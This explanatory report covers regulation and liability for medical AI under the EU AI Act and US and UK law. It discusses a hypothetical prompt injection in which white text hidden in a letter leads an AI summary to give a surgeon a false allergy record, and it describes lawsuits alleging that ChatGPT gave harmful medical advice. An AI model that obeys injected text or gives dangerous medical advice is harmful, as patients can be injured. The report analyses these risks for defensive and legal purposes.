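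Under the EU AI Act, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment. Article 15 will apply to these products from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned, because of an amendment that took effect in July 2026. Systems already on sale by then will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. The Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients separately, and its high-risk duties for that list start on December 2, 2027.

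Even the 2028 date may not apply to devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the device rules so that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would not apply directly to medical devices. Later legislation could bring similar requirements into device law.

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software with a medical purpose, and makers of many lower-risk products can declare their own compliance. Great Britain has no equivalent of Article 15, but its approach to documentation tools can be stricter than the American one. According to NHS England's 2025 guidance on medical scribes, a product that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to be a medical device.

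### Whether the rules ignore adversarial attacks

Lee and colleagues, who got chatbots to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy, wrote in December 2025 that FDA and European rules "lack adversarial-robustness requirements or mandatory red-team evaluation", in which testers act as attackers. They argue that tests before sale therefore miss weaknesses that appear only under attack.

| Rule | What it asks for | When it binds |
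|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Reasonable assurance of cybersecurity in connected devices | Since March 2023 |
| FDA's cybersecurity guidance | Tests with misuse, unexpected inputs and simulated break-ins | Never, as it is a recommendation |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | IT security, including protection against unauthorised access | Since May 2021 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models | Since August 2025 |
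| AI Act, Article 15 | Resistance to attempts to alter a high-risk system's outputs | From August 2028 for medical devices |

The claim is too strong as a description of what the rules say. Section 524B was more than two years old when the paper appeared, and FDA had published an earlier edition of its cybersecurity guidance in June 2025. FDA can refuse to clear a device with inadequate security, so a maker that ignores the guidance risks being refused. The EU had adopted Article 15 in 2024, and Article 55 already required developers of some general-purpose models to do adversarial testing.

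The claim is more accurate as a description of how the rules protect patients. US law does not explicitly require a maker to test its medical AI against injected text. Article 55 of the EU AI Act concerns large-scale risks from the model, such as help with building weapons, so a developer could comply without testing advice about drugs in pregnancy. Article 15 is the closest match, but it won't apply to medical devices for at least another 20 months.

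The chatbots in the experiment were general-purpose models, which reveals a regulatory gap that the paper does not discuss. Stricter tests for medical devices would protect a pregnant woman only if the chatbot she used counted as a medical device. Regulators would have to decide when a general-purpose chatbot that gives medical advice meets that definition before they could apply the tests to the products in this experiment.

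### Who might be liable for an injury

Suppose the surgeon believes the summary, and the woman has a severe allergic reaction to a penicillin-type antibiotic during her operation. In a US negligence case, she would have to show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her injury. She could bring claims against several people and organisations at once.

The attacker is most clearly to blame. Someone who deliberately falsified an allergy could face criminal charges as well as a civil claim. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lists interference with a person's medical treatment among the harms that can support a lawsuit. But the Act requires unauthorised access or damage to a computer system, and the attacker might argue that altering a letter was neither. A bigger problem is that nobody may ever identify the attacker, or the attacker may have no money.

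The app's developer is easier to find. It would probably argue that a criminal caused the injury, but this defence is weak if the crime was foreseeable, and security agencies have been warning about prompt injection for years. The woman could point to an affordable precaution, such as comparing the letter with the allergy list in her record. She could also claim that the app was a defective product. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product for this purpose, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI.

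A developer that built its app on another company's model might try to shift part of the blame to that company. The company could reply that the developer chose what went into the model's context and which checks to run on its output. Their contract may decide who ultimately pays.

The hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence. It could also be at fault for buying the app without testing it, or for giving staff too little time to check the summaries. A hospital that had tested the app on letters containing false statements would be in a much better position to defend itself.

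To decide whether the surgeon was negligent, a court would ask what a reasonably careful colleague would have done. Surgical teams routinely ask patients about allergies, and this patient's record still listed hers. Relying on the summary alone could therefore be negligent, even though nobody would expect a surgeon to notice white text on a white page.

The woman may receive less compensation if nobody can find the attacker. In some US states, a court can assign a share of the fault to someone who is absent from the case, and the defendants then pay only their own shares. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, however, does not let a manufacturer pay less because a third party exploited a defect in its product. The directive covers software sold from December 9, 2026, and treats weak cybersecurity as a possible defect.

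She would also need evidence of the attack. The summary might show only that the app got her allergy wrong, which could look like an ordinary model error. To prove injection, her lawyers would need the original letter and a log of what the model read, and the developer or hospital would probably hold the log.

### The Winters lawsuit

A California case may help settle whether a chatbot's developer is responsible for medical advice at all. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026. Winters alleges that ChatGPT gave him harmful advice while running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the case involves no attacker.

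According to the complaint, as summarised in ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, from June 2024 the chatbot diagnosed Winters, who had been having dizzy spells, with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. ChatGPT allegedly told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and that his condition would deserve professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes (Quartz, 2026). Small (2026), in *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI*, reports that he spent weeks in the recliner before going to hospital in July 2025 with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Sitting still for long periods can make such clots more likely.

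Winters's claims include negligence and the "unauthorized practice of medicine", according to MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis* (2026). Neither requires the court to decide that ChatGPT is a medical device. These are allegations, and he would have to prove that the advice, rather than his illness or his own decisions, caused the delay in treatment.

Small describes the case as reportedly the first of its kind, but that depends on how narrowly one defines the category. In May, a college student's family had already sued OpenAI over his overdose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT recommended mixing the sedative Xanax with kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects. Their complaint doesn't describe an attacker either.

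If Winters wins, a patient injured by a prompt-injected recommendation could cite his case to argue that a chatbot's developer owes its users a duty of care. The developer could still argue that someone else's crime caused the harm. If Winters loses because the court finds no such duty, the patient would face the same obstacle. If he loses because he cannot prove what caused the delay, the ruling would matter much less to later cases.

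### Whether injected text has injured a patient

The injection experiments and security tests described so far used scripts, fictional people or old records in place of live patients, so they hurt no one. They cannot show whether an attack has injured a patient elsewhere, and incident databases offer only uncertain evidence.

Such databases can overcount. Lee and colleagues' study was a simulation with no patients, but according to the AI-generated explanation in its OECD monitor entry, the attacks show "realized risk rather than mere potential".

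Official reports are more likely to undercount these incidents. FDA's device reporting system would not be expected to receive reports about a letter-reading tool that falls outside the device rules, or about a general chatbot whose maker does not regard it as a device. Even when a report is compulsory, a hospital may see only that a patient with a known penicillin allergy received penicillin. That is a familiar medication error with many possible causes, and staff would have to examine the model's input text to find out that someone caused this one deliberately.
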